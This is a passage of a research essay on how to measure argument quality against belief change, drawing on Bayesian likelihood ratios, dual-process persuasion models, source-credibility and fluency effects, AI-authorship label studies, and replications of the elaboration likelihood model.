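O'Keefe also quotes a scheme for appeals to experts, which consists of six requirements from the philosopher Douglas Walton. The claim should fall within the expert's field, the expert should be a real one and not just a celebrity, and it matters how authoritative he is. There should also be a way to resolve disagreements with other experts, the expert should be able to cite evidence, and people should interpret him correctly. The Princeton professor in the 1981 experiment met the first requirement, since he was a professor of education speaking about exams, but the students could not tell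 whether other experts agreed with him. The experimenters treated his name as a cue, but it could also be a premise in a reasonable argument.

Schemes are less useful for judging how much support an argument provides. Hahn compares two arguments with the same structure. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't, and the other is that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. The drug argument is clearly better, and it is stronger after fifty careful trials than after one sloppy trial, although its structure stays the same. To compare an argument's quality with the size of a belief shift, researchers need a standard that measures quality in degrees.

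### How far an argument should move a reader

Hahn and the psychologist Mike Oaksford proposed such a standard in 2007. They treat a belief as a probability and an argument as evidence. How much the evidence should change the belief depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the probability of a claim C after someone learns evidence e:

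P(C given e) = P(e given C) × P(C) / P(e)

The same rule gives the probability that the claim is false, with "not C" in place of C. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(e) and leaves a simpler rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. *Prior* odds are those before the evidence, and *posterior* odds are those after it.

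Suppose a city tries the 20-mile limit on a few streets for a year and injuries on those streets fall. If the limit reduces injuries, let the chance of such a fall be 60 per cent. If it makes no difference, let the chance be 20 per cent, since injuries also vary by luck. The likelihood ratio is then 60/20, or 3. Three residents who accept these figures but start with different beliefs about whether the limit reduces injuries should respond as follows:

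| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Warranted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 57 to 1 | 98.3% | 3.3 points |

The residents have read the same argument, and it is equally strong for each of them, yet the shifts it warrants range from about 3 points to 25. It would not warrant a shift of more than about 27 points from any starting belief. A better argument can even warrant a smaller shift than a worse one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should move someone from 95 to 99.5 per cent, or 4.5 points, while evidence with a ratio of only 1.5 should move someone from 50 to 60 per cent, or 10 points. A researcher who ranks arguments by the shifts they cause, across topics on which people start with different beliefs, may therefore get the order wrong even if every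 reader is perfectly rational.

Hahn points out that the problem disappears when researchers compare arguments for the same claim among people with the same prior belief, because the stronger argument should then cause the larger shift. Random assignment roughly meets this condition by giving each group of readers about the same mix of starting beliefs. For other comparisons, researchers can use measures that don't depend on the prior, such as the factor by which the odds change. All three residents should multiply their odds by 3.

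Even then, researchers would be measuring how far people moved, not how far they should have moved. Someone who goes from 50 to 62 per cent, as Ruth and Owen did, has responded as if the argument had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the correct ratio was 3, they moved 13 points too little. If it was only 1.1, which warrants a move to about 52, they moved nearly 10 points too far. Similarly, a chatbot that used the street trial to take people from 10 to 60 per cent would move them 35 points further than the evidence warrants, but it would score higher on persuasiveness than a chatbot that took them to 25, where they should be.

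The likelihood ratio also explains why the drug argument is better than the ghost argument. Suppose that a safe drug never causes serious side effects and that a trial of a harmful drug has a 50 per cent chance of missing them. One trial that finds no side effects then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety, enough to raise someone's confidence that the drug is safe from 50 to 67 per cent. Ten such independent trials have a combined ratio of 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, which raises that confidence from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If nobody has run a trial, nobody will have found side effects whether or not the drug is safe, so the ratio is 1 and the argument should not change anyone's mind. The ghost argument is about as weak, since people would probably have failed to disprove the existence of ghosts whether or not ghosts exist.

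These calculations apply directly to claims that are true or false, such as the claim that the limit reduces injuries. Many persuasion studies instead ask how far people agree that a government should do something. A rating of 62 on such a question partly reflects what people value, so it is not a probability of 62 per cent. Bayes' rule can still determine how much a reader's factual beliefs should change, but not how many points their agreement rating should move as a result.

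### Why accept this standard, and whose numbers to use

One of Hahn's two reasons for accepting the rules of probability as a standard is that people who break them can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance that it will stay dry. By her own estimates, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

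The other reason is accuracy. Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematical results show that, on this measure, people minimise their inaccuracy by having coherent probabilities and revising them by Bayes' rule. If claims with as much support as the resident's are true three times in four, ending at 75 per cent, as the resident should, gives an average error of about 0.19. Stopping short at 62 raises the error to about 0.20, and overshooting to 95 raises it to about 0.23.

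Critics object that people disagree about the numbers the standard requires. The two sides in a dispute usually start with different priors, and they may also disagree about the likelihoods. A sceptic about the speed limit might say that injuries often fall after a bad year, so the chance of a fall would be 50 per cent even if the limit did nothing. On her figures the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, and someone who starts at 50 per cent should move only to about 55 per cent, not 75. The standard doesn't settle which figure is right, so the dispute about the argument seems to have become one about numbers.

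The objection about priors is easier to answer, because the likelihood ratio doesn't include them. A resident who starts at 10 per cent and one who starts at 95 per cent can agree that the street trial has a ratio of 3 and still disagree about the limit.

Likelihoods are harder, but people are not free to choose whatever numbers suit them. The dispute with the sceptic is about how often injuries fall on streets where the limit stays the same, and the city could look that up. Her answer also commits her to other conclusions. If the chance of a fall in injuries is 60 per cent when the limit works and 50 per cent when it doesn't, the chance of no fall is 40 per cent and 50 per cent respectively. A trial with no fall would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which should lower someone's confidence that the limit works from 50 per cent to only about 44. She cannot consistently dismiss a fall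 as luck and then treat the absence of one as proof that the limit has failed. Hahn makes the general point that the probabilities people assign also determine the strength of related arguments.

This answer works well where records exist or where people can test one another's consistency. It helps less with unprecedented events, for which reasonable people may propose ratios of 1.2 and 3 with no way to settle the disagreement. The standard then gives a range of warranted shifts. Hahn thinks it unrealistic to ask for more, since probability theory, like logic, can show what follows from premises but not whether they are true. Someone would still have to find out that Owen's 71 per cent was invented. But the case against measuring quality by raw shifts does not depend on agreement about the ratio, because for any ratio other than 1 the warranted shift varies with the starting belief.

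Researchers may not need exact numbers for many purposes. O'Keefe notes that people can often agree that one argument is better than another even when they disagree about which theory explains why.

### Whether good practice persuades

With some independent standard in hand, researchers can ask whether arguing well helps or hurts persuasion. O'Keefe did so in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), drawing on his reviews of earlier experiments. His standard came mainly from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation with rules for how people should conduct a critical discussion. They should state their claim clearly, for instance, and defend it against objections. For each practice he reported the average correlation with persuasion:

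| What the message does | Compared with | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its conclusion | Leaving it unstated | 17 | 0.10 |
| Gives a specific recommendation | A general one | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names its sources of information | Leaving them out | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out its supporting arguments | Leaving them incomplete | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raises objections and refutes them | Ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
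| Raises objections without refuting them | Ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |

Explicit arguments were more persuasive on average, though advocates sometimes fear that they invite criticism. The effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that about 55 per cent of those who read the better version were persuaded, compared with 45 per cent of those who read the other.

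The results concern how people argue more than how well their reasons support the conclusion. A writer can follow all these practices while defending a false claim. Owen's leaflet might have persuaded more people if its author had invented a source for the statistic, although studies comparing messages with and without named sources typically used sources that people would have thought good. The last row also hints that persuading readers can conflict with informing them. O'Keefe thinks that someone who raises an objection without answering it has failed to defend their position. But an honest writer may know of an objection she cannot answer, and mentioning it will tend to make her less persuasive while leaving her readers better informed.

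O'Keefe turned to clearer conflicts in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006). There is some evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who see more danger are less likely to smoke. A health campaigner who corrected the mistake would give people better information but might lead more of them to smoke. For people who already want to exercise but doubt that they can, the most effective message tells them that they are able to, but it may also suggest that people in poor health have only themselves to blame. This is an ethical problem, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007) concludes that persuasive success and good practice may not be entirely compatible.

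The case most relevant to measuring quality by belief change involves only a choice of words. People view an operation more favourably when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than that 10 per cent die. Both figures give the same information and support having the operation equally well, so the difference in their persuasive effect cannot be a difference in the quality of the evidence. O'Keefe thinks most people would see something wrong with deliberately picking one of these wordings for its effect. He is at first untroubled by a similar choice, between telling patients what they may gain by taking their blood-pressure medicine and what they may lose by not taking it, because the underlying argument stays the same. On reflection he has doubts about that choice too, since people don't realise that the other wording might have led them to decide differently.

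## The view that source and wording can be evidence

Patients who are more willing to have an operation when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate may be responding reasonably, because the doctor's choice of which figure to quote may be evidence of her opinion. Suppose that doctors who recommend an operation quote the survival rate 80 per cent of the time, while doctors who have doubts quote it 40 per cent of the time. Hearing the survival rate is then evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, that the doctor recommends the operation, and a patient who trusts her judgement has a reason to be more willing. If an experimenter chose the wording by tossing a coin, it provides no such evidence, though the patient may not know about the coin.

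The third view generalises from cases like this one. If a speaker's identity and choice of words can be evidence of whether a claim is true, then psychologists who contrast arguments with cues have misplaced the boundary between them.

### Cues as premises

The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson made this criticism of the elaboration likelihood model and related models. In *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999), they proposed a *unimodel*, in which people are always persuaded in the same way, by drawing conclusions from whatever they take to be evidence.

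In their example, a noted environmental specialist called Dr. Smith says that governments should prohibit the use of freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One reader already believes that governments should prohibit anything that thins the ozone layer, so she agrees once she accepts Smith's claim about freon. Another reader has no opinion about ozone but believes that experts are right, so he agrees because Smith is an expert. The elaboration likelihood model would place the first reader on the central route and the second on the peripheral route. But both readers applied a general belief to a particular fact, and the second used Smith's expertise as a premise just as the first used his claim about freon.

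Kruglanski and Thompson compare arguments and cues to tablets and caplets of the same painkiller. A researcher who gave people large tablets and small caplets might wrongly conclude that the two forms work differently. Kruglanski and Thompson think persuasion researchers made this kind of mistake. In the 1981 experiment on the senior comprehensive exam, students learned who the source was from a short statement and then heard eight developed arguments. In all thirteen well-known experiments that Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed, the cue seemed easier to take in than the arguments, and it never came after them. Students with no stake in the exam may therefore have relied on the source because this information was short and came early.

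To test this, they made the information about the source long. About 100 students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr. Whittaker, followed by his letter in favour of the exam. For some students, the résumé described work on university curricula, and for others, work on physical education in elementary schools. A separate experiment with 174 students left the source alone and varied two sets of arguments, a pair of single sentences at the start and six longer arguments afterwards. Students in both experiments rated the exam from −4 to 4, and the ratings differed as follows:

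| What varied | Gap among uninvolved students | Gap among involved students |
|---|---|---|
| Long résumé: expert minus non-expert | −0.53 | 1.17 |
| Short early arguments: strong minus weak | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Long later arguments: strong minus weak | 0.08 | 1.61 |

The long résumé swayed only the students who had a stake in the exam, as arguments had in 1981, while the short arguments swayed only those without a stake, as the expert's name had in 1981. Similarly, when students with a stake had to memorise a nine-digit number while reading, the long résumé no longer made the expert more persuasive, but a two-sentence summary of it still did.

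These experiments were small, and some results are odd. For example, distracted students who read the long résumé tended to prefer the non-expert's proposal, though the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if sources as such matter mainly to people who are not thinking.

In *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, Kruglanski and Thompson answered fifteen commentaries on their article, including one by Petty and colleagues. Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can reply that cues and source information were never the same thing in the model. Under the model, a student who thinks hard about a page of credentials should respond to what it says. But this reply fits less well with the model's treatment of inferences about a speaker's honesty, which are classified as peripheral even when they take careful thought.

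Another possible reply is that the expert's résumé made students read the letter more favorably. The letter's arguments were a mix of strong and weak, which leaves room for such a bias. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by having students list their thoughts. The long résumé had its effect through thoughts about the exam in general and new arguments that students came up with themselves, not through thoughts about the letter's arguments. A defender could count those thoughts as elaboration too, since they concern the merits of the exam.

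Researchers still disagree over whether persuasion works through one process or two. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion* (2022) favors the two-process elaboration likelihood model over the unimodel, on the grounds that the unimodel explains nothing the older model cannot, and that separating the two processes helps researchers understand when and how attitudes change. In *Dual or unified routes of persuasion*, Fennell (2015) reports an experiment in which 174 people read health messages on Twitter. The experiment found none of the interactions that the elaboration likelihood model predicts and partial support for the unimodel.

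Which theory is correct matters less for the question of argument quality, because both describe how people respond to information and leave open how they should. Kruglanski and Thompson themselves treat relevance as subjective. For example, a devout reader may give scripture more weight than a flawless secular argument, and someone who distrusts institutions may prefer a faulty argument to an expert's opinion. The reader who agreed with Dr. Smith because experts are right reasoned validly from his premise, but whether the premise was good depends on how often experts are right.

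### What a source's word is worth

The likelihood ratio gives a way to measure this. Suppose an adviser knows whether a claim is true with probability *r*, and says honestly what she knows. Otherwise she guesses, with an even chance of saying "true" or "false". If the claim is true, she will say "true" whenever she knows the answer and half the time when she doesn't:

P("true" given that the claim is true) = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

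If the claim is false, she will say "true" only when she guesses wrongly:

P("true" given that the claim is false) = (1 − r)/2

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the strength of her word as evidence:

likelihood ratio = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The table shows how far her word should move someone who has no other evidence about the claim beyond their starting belief:

| r | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, starting at 50% | Belief after, starting at 10% |
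|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 90% | 50% |

An adviser who knows the answer only half the time provides as much support as the year-long street trial of the lower speed limit, since both have a ratio of 3. Someone who defers to an adviser with an *r* of 0.8, without hearing a single argument, should therefore change their belief more than someone who reads about the trial. Deference can reasonably produce large belief shifts.

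An adviser with an *r* of 0.24 who stated an opinion without giving any argument would justify the same 12-point shift, from 50 to 62, that Ruth and Owen made. A researcher who sees only the shift therefore can't tell whether a reader weighed a modest argument or trusted a modestly reliable person.

A source's reliability is hard to separate from the quality of its argument, even in principle, because most arguments contain premises that readers have to take on someone's word. Owen could not count child deaths in other cities, so how much the leaflet's figure of 71 per cent should have moved him depended on how likely its writer was to report such a figure accurately.

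A careful listener should more readily believe statistics she cannot check if they come from a more reliable source. Yet in the 1981 experiment, the Carnegie Commission's name added almost nothing to strong arguments among involved students. On the first view, this was because they were weighing the arguments themselves. They may instead have thought that a school class could copy figures from a report as well as a commission could, which would be sensible. Or they may have been so focused on the arguments that they neglected evidence about whether the premises were true.

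Deference stops being reasonable when the cue that prompts it does not track reliability. Suppose half the people who give advice on a topic have an *r* of 0.8 and half have an *r* of 0.2, and a reader can't tell which is which. Averaging over the two kinds, she should treat an adviser's word as having a ratio of 3. A title such as "Doctor" should change this only if reliable advisers are more likely to have it:

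- If all the reliable advisers have the title and none of the others do, the ratio for someone with the title rises to 9.
- If 80 per cent of the reliable advisers and 40 per cent of the others have it, the ratio rises to 4.
- If anyone can buy the title and both kinds do so equally often, the ratio stays at 3.

In the last case, the adviser's word is still some evidence, but a reader is wrong to trust it more because of the title.

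The calculation also assumes that the adviser would have said something else if the facts had been different. A spokesman who will call a product safe whether or not it is has a ratio of 1, however much he knows. Sources count separately only if they are independent. Two advisers with an *r* of 0.8 who reach the same answer on their own have a combined ratio of 81, which should take someone from 50 per cent to nearly 99. If one of them is repeating what the other told her, the ratio is still 9 and the belief should rise only to 90 per cent.

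Finally, a source's word adds little for someone who can check the reasoning. A student who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents no longer needs a mathematician's opinion. If a professor who said 10 cents still swayed her, she would be giving weight to evidence that her proof had made redundant.

On the third view, many readers who would count as careless on the first are responding reasonably. But this view also makes belief change a worse guide to argument quality, because a reader may be right to move 40 points on an expert's word even if the expert's stated arguments are poor.

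### How credibility effects fade

A credible source has a moderate advantage when measured straight after a message. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues put this advantage at 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel found in *The Effects of Source Credibility* that people who weren't thinking much were the most influenced by the source only if they had no earlier attitude to the topic and could not form one from the content of the message. In such cases, the effect of credibility decayed rapidly.

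For example, in *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated how credible they found statements about products, some labelled as advertising and others as coming from trustworthy product testers. The label made a large difference when people first saw the statements and a much smaller one in a later test. It also mattered more for statements that were plausible to begin with.

Fading can also help a bad source. Suppose someone reads a false news story with a warning attached and disbelieves it. Weeks later she remembers the story but no longer connects it with the warning, and her belief in it rises. Psychologists call this the *sleeper effect*, and *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* uses it to explain why debunked stories may keep influencing people.

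If a source's word is evidence, forgetting the source is no reason to change one's mind. Suppose a person raised her confidence in a claim from 50 to 75 per cent in March on an adviser's word, and had good grounds for doing so. Those grounds are just as good in June, even if she can't recall them. But people seem to rebuild their opinions partly from what they still remember, and they remember what was said more often than who said it. A rating taken immediately therefore reflects the source more than one taken a month later, and two researchers who test the same message at different times may be measuring responses to different evidence.

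### When ease is a sign of truth

Wording can influence belief even when it carries no information about the speaker's opinion. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz had people judge whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The statements were printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background, and people were more likely to judge the easily read ones true. The experimenters had chosen the colours, so how easy a statement was to read was not evidence of whether it was true.

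Repetition also makes a statement more believable, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes several explanations. One is that people read a statement more easily the second time and take this fluency as a sign of truth. Another is that they remember the statement but forget that they saw it earlier in the same experiment, so they attribute it to some other source and find it more credible. If fluency is the explanation, the effect should shrink when people realise why the statement feels familiar.

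Whether it is an error to believe a statement more because it is familiar depends on whether familiarity tracks truth. Suppose that teachers, reference books and friends repeat true statements more often than false ones, so that a person has already met 30 per cent of the true statements on a topic but only 10 per cent of the false ones. A true statement is then three times as likely to be familiar as a false one, which gives familiarity a likelihood ratio of 3. In an experiment that repeats true and false statements equally often, the ratio is 1, and familiarity is no evidence of truth. A participant who trusts it is using a rule that may work well elsewhere, but the experiment is designed to make it fail. The rule would also fail, and do more harm, where a government or an advertiser repeats a falsehood on purpose.

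People can learn that ease of reading no longer goes with truth. Christian Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained participants on statements that were easy to read when they were false. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to judge easy statements false. This suggests that people rely on ease because it has been a useful sign of truth, and that they can stop if they get clear feedback. Outside a laboratory, though, readers seldom find out promptly which of the statements they believed were false.

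Fluent prose may once have been some evidence that its author had researched the subject. Suppose 80 per cent of writers who have done research produce clear, well-organised text, compared with 40 per cent of those who haven't. The first group is twice as likely to write clearly, so a reader who was 50 per cent confident that a writer had done research should become 67 per cent confident on seeing clear text. If both groups have a language model write their drafts, the figures might become 95 and 90 per cent. The ratio would then fall from 2 to about 1.06, and clear text should raise the same reader's confidence only to 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but the ratio must approach 1 as the two groups' prose becomes equally clear. Readers who still trust clear prose as much as before will then trust it too much, though it would still help them follow the reasoning and look for faults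 in it.

### Labels that say who wrote the text

If readers can no longer tell from the prose who wrote a text, they might learn it from a label. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will read it more critically. Experiments on such labels use the same text and vary only what people believe about its author, so they isolate the effect of the source.

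In *Label Over Logic* (January 2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues gave 505 American adults a brief introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition or a hasty generalisation. Depending on their group, participants read that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they read nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

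The average ratings of the fallacious comments were:

| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with similar ratings under every label. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, but the gap was only about half a point among people who saw a human label. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so the result mainly reflects leniency towards humans rather than prejudice against machines. It held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled which label they had seen.

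This leniency is hard to defend as a use of evidence. The label could have been evidence about a factual premise that readers couldn't check, but they were rating the logic, which was on the page and doesn't depend on who wrote it. If participants had treated human authorship as a sign of good reasoning, they should also have rated sound comments higher under a human label. They didn't, although the scale left room for it. More likely, the label made people look less hard for faults. Readers who assume a comment is fine until they find a fault will rate sound comments much the same however closely they read, but they will miss more fallacies if they read quickly. Participants in the two groups with the higher ratings did finish sooner, in about 25 minutes on average compared with 28 in the other groups, and they were no less confident in their judgements.

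Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments and labels to three language models from 2025. No model's ratings differed significantly between labels after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.66 points. All three separated sound from fallacious comments better than people who saw a human label, but less well than people who saw no label. The models were comparatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, while people were comparatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas.

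Labels made no such difference when researchers measured belief. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the AI label probably removed no more than about 30 per cent of the average effect. The increase in support with the AI label differed from the increase with no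 label by only 0.11 points.

Some results hint that the label has a small effect. Among participants who believed what they read about the author, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, and older people moved about 3 points less when the author was labeled as AI. But Boissin and colleagues (2025) found, in line with the main result, that conversations with an AI had similar effects when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

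The difference between judging an argument and believing its conclusion can't fully explain why labels have an effect in some studies but not others. People asked to rate a comment may also be rating the person who made it, while people asked whether colleges should pay athletes are thinking about colleges. Consistent with this, Nahar and colleagues found that people trusted the commenter more under a human label. But Gallegos and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the message was, and labels didn't change those ratings either.

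The studies used different labels. Nahar and colleagues contrasted a human with an AI without saying what either knew, while Gallegos and colleagues described both sources as experts. By the testimony calculation, readers who think two experts are equally reliable should respond to them equally, so equal shifts do not show that readers ignored the source.

The texts differed even more. GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, as the researchers had instructed, and the researchers then corrected any factual errors. These messages were more like the sound comments in the other study than the fallacious ones, and labels did not affect how people rated the sound comments. The two studies may therefore agree, since a label that discourages people from looking for faults can do little when there are few to find. Researchers could test this by attaching the labels to both flawed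 and sound messages, then recording ratings of the logic as well as changes in belief.

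## Whether careful readers notice weak arguments

A label that discourages people from looking for faults in an argument does harm only if they would otherwise have found some. One view is that careful readers usually would, because people who think about a weak argument tend to see what is wrong with it. Another view is that this can't be assumed, because careful readers may like a message for reasons that have little to do with how well it supports its conclusion.

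In most of the evidence, researchers sort messages into strong and weak with a pretest, then test whether people who think more distinguish more sharply between the two. Far fewer studies test whether readers notice when the reasons given for a claim don't support it.

### The prediction and a large replication

The 1981 exam experiment had about 18 students in each condition, but many later studies followed its design. In 2015 Carpenter combined 134 effects in a meta-analysis, which, according to Simply Psychology, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction that argument quality matters more to people who think more. This is stronger evidence than any single experiment, but weaknesses in the original studies also affect the combined result. If researchers mostly published the experiments that supported the prediction, the average effect will be too large.

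A replication with a plan fixed in advance avoids this problem. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) retested ten psychological findings with students at twenty sites in the United States and Canada. One came from a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris on *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. If people who enjoy thinking scrutinise messages more, the strength of the arguments should affect them more.

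In the 1983 experiment, students who had scored in the top or bottom third for need for cognition read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their own university. The strong arguments did better with both groups, but the gap was larger among students who enjoyed thinking. The replication found this:

| | 1983 experiment | Many Labs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | about 114 | 2,365 |
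| Effect of strong versus weak arguments | 0.59 | 0.033 |
| Interaction with need for cognition | 0.17 | 0.00005 |

The effects are in *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain. The effect was 59 per cent in the original experiment and 3.3 per cent in the replication. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the strong message would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the weak message about 96 per cent of the time in the original and about 60 per cent of the time in the replication. The ratings measure what students thought of the arguments, not how far their beliefs moved.

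Ebersole and colleagues did not find the predicted interaction between argument strength and need for cognition. Strong arguments got significantly better ratings at nine of the twenty sites, but the interaction was not significant at any of them. They considered several possible explanations. Their six-item scale measured need for cognition less reliably than the original 34 items, which would shrink the interaction but probably not eliminate it in so large a sample. The interaction was still absent when they compared only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as the original experiment had done. The small gap between the strong and weak messages did not seem to explain the result either, since sites with a larger gap tended, if anything, to have a weaker interaction.

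### What a failed prediction can show

Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had several limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and reported that the interaction appeared under a revised procedure but not under the one from Many Labs 3. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated this comparison with 1,219 people in nine places. They found the interaction under the revised procedure, with an *f squared* of 0.025. *F squared* is the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained. It was about 0.20 in the 1983 experiment, roughly eight times as large, but that experiment compared only people with extreme scores, which exaggerates such effects.

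The revised procedure did not produce a significantly larger interaction than the old one, so it remains unclear whether the old procedure caused the earlier failure. A difference between two small interactions is hard to detect even with 1,219 people. Ebersole and colleagues recommend that future studies use the revised procedure with large samples.

The episode shows how hard it is to test a theory that defines its manipulations by their effects. A doctor who defined a full dose of a drug as whatever amount lowers blood pressure could explain any failed trial by saying that the dose was too small. Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can explain failures in a similar way, as O'Keefe warned in 1990. The doctor could make her claim testable by stating the dose in milligrams before the trial. Luttrell and colleagues did something comparable when they committed to a procedure that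 other researchers could run and that might have failed.

After this exchange, the preference for strong messages looks solid but modest, and its dependence on need for cognition looks small. Studies that varied how much people think in other ways have also given mixed results. In *The danger of not being typical*, an experiment on a bank's webpage, strong messages raised people's ratings of the bank as an employer by 0.64 points. The researchers gave some people a working-memory task to leave them less attention for the arguments, but the task did not change the benefit of a strong message. *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* asked people to judge how far a fictitious character would believe a claim. Argument quality and source reliability both affected these judgments, and the character's level of elaboration did not change the size of either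 effect.

None of this establishes that readers were responding to quality, since a pretest cannot show which message argues better.

### Planted flaws that almost nobody mentioned

To test that, someone has to assess the arguments first and then vary their quality. Van Enschot-Van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken (2003), in *The Concept of Argument Quality in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, took up the problem with the classic exam messages. The conference version of their study, *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’*, gives the figures behind the two judges' verdict that the nine strong arguments were better than the nine weak ones. The judges had classed each answer to their critical questions as favourable to the argument, unfavourable or neutral:

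| Share of answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 90% | 71% |
| Unfavourable | 3% | 25% |
| Unfavourable, about whether the exam would have the claimed effect | 3% | 15% |
| Unfavourable, about whether the effect is desirable | 0% | 11% |

The paper does not mention hiding from the judges which arguments Petty and Cacioppo had called strong, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. But the judges found that the weak arguments had poorer support as well as less attractive consequences. The lay readers who judged the same messages for Areni and Lutz noticed only the difference in attractiveness, so they seem to have missed real gaps in the support.

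The Nijmegen researchers then planted such gaps on purpose. They wrote a case for an oral final exam that promised three benefits, and made a second version with the same benefits but poorer support:

- Average grades had risen by 34 per cent after a university introduced the exam. The flawed version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which might explain the rise.
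- The exam had made teachers better. The sound version cited the Ministry of Education, and the flawed one cited a teacher at Ghent University, who was in effect praising his own improvement.
- Graduates earned higher starting salaries. The sound version gave examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven. The flawed one gave a single example, from a hotel and catering school.

Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen each read one version. Half read that the exam would be introduced at their own university the following year, and the other half read that it would be introduced at Leiden in about ten years. The students then spent three minutes listing their thoughts and rated the exam on four five-point scales.

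The flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who might have to take the exam. They also didn't change how many favourable or unfavourable thoughts the students listed. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned the flaws. Half the students had read the flawed version, and they probably listed about 150 of the thoughts, so about one in 75 of theirs did so. The thoughts did reflect the students' views of the exam, because students with more favourable thoughts also rated it more highly, with a correlation of 0.59. But the students were thinking about things other than the flaws, and some of those who might have to take the exam found it sensible and good, but also unwanted and unpleasant.

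The experiment had only 15 students in each of its four conditions. If the planted flaws had affected readers as much as the difference between strong and weak messages did in Many Labs 3, a comparison of 30 readers with 30 others would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Among the 30 supposedly involved students, the chance would have been about one in six. The attempt to vary involvement was also weak. The two groups' reported involvement differed by about half a standard deviation, which is significant only on a one-sided test, so the involved students may not have read very closely.

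The lack of an effect on attitudes is therefore poor evidence that soundness doesn't matter. The 2 thoughts out of 302 are harder to dismiss, because that count doesn't depend on detecting a small difference between averages. Still, a student may notice a flaw without writing it down. The Nijmegen researchers suspected that the attractiveness of the benefits makes strong messages persuasive, but they had not varied it. They recommended an experiment that would vary attractiveness while holding the support constant.

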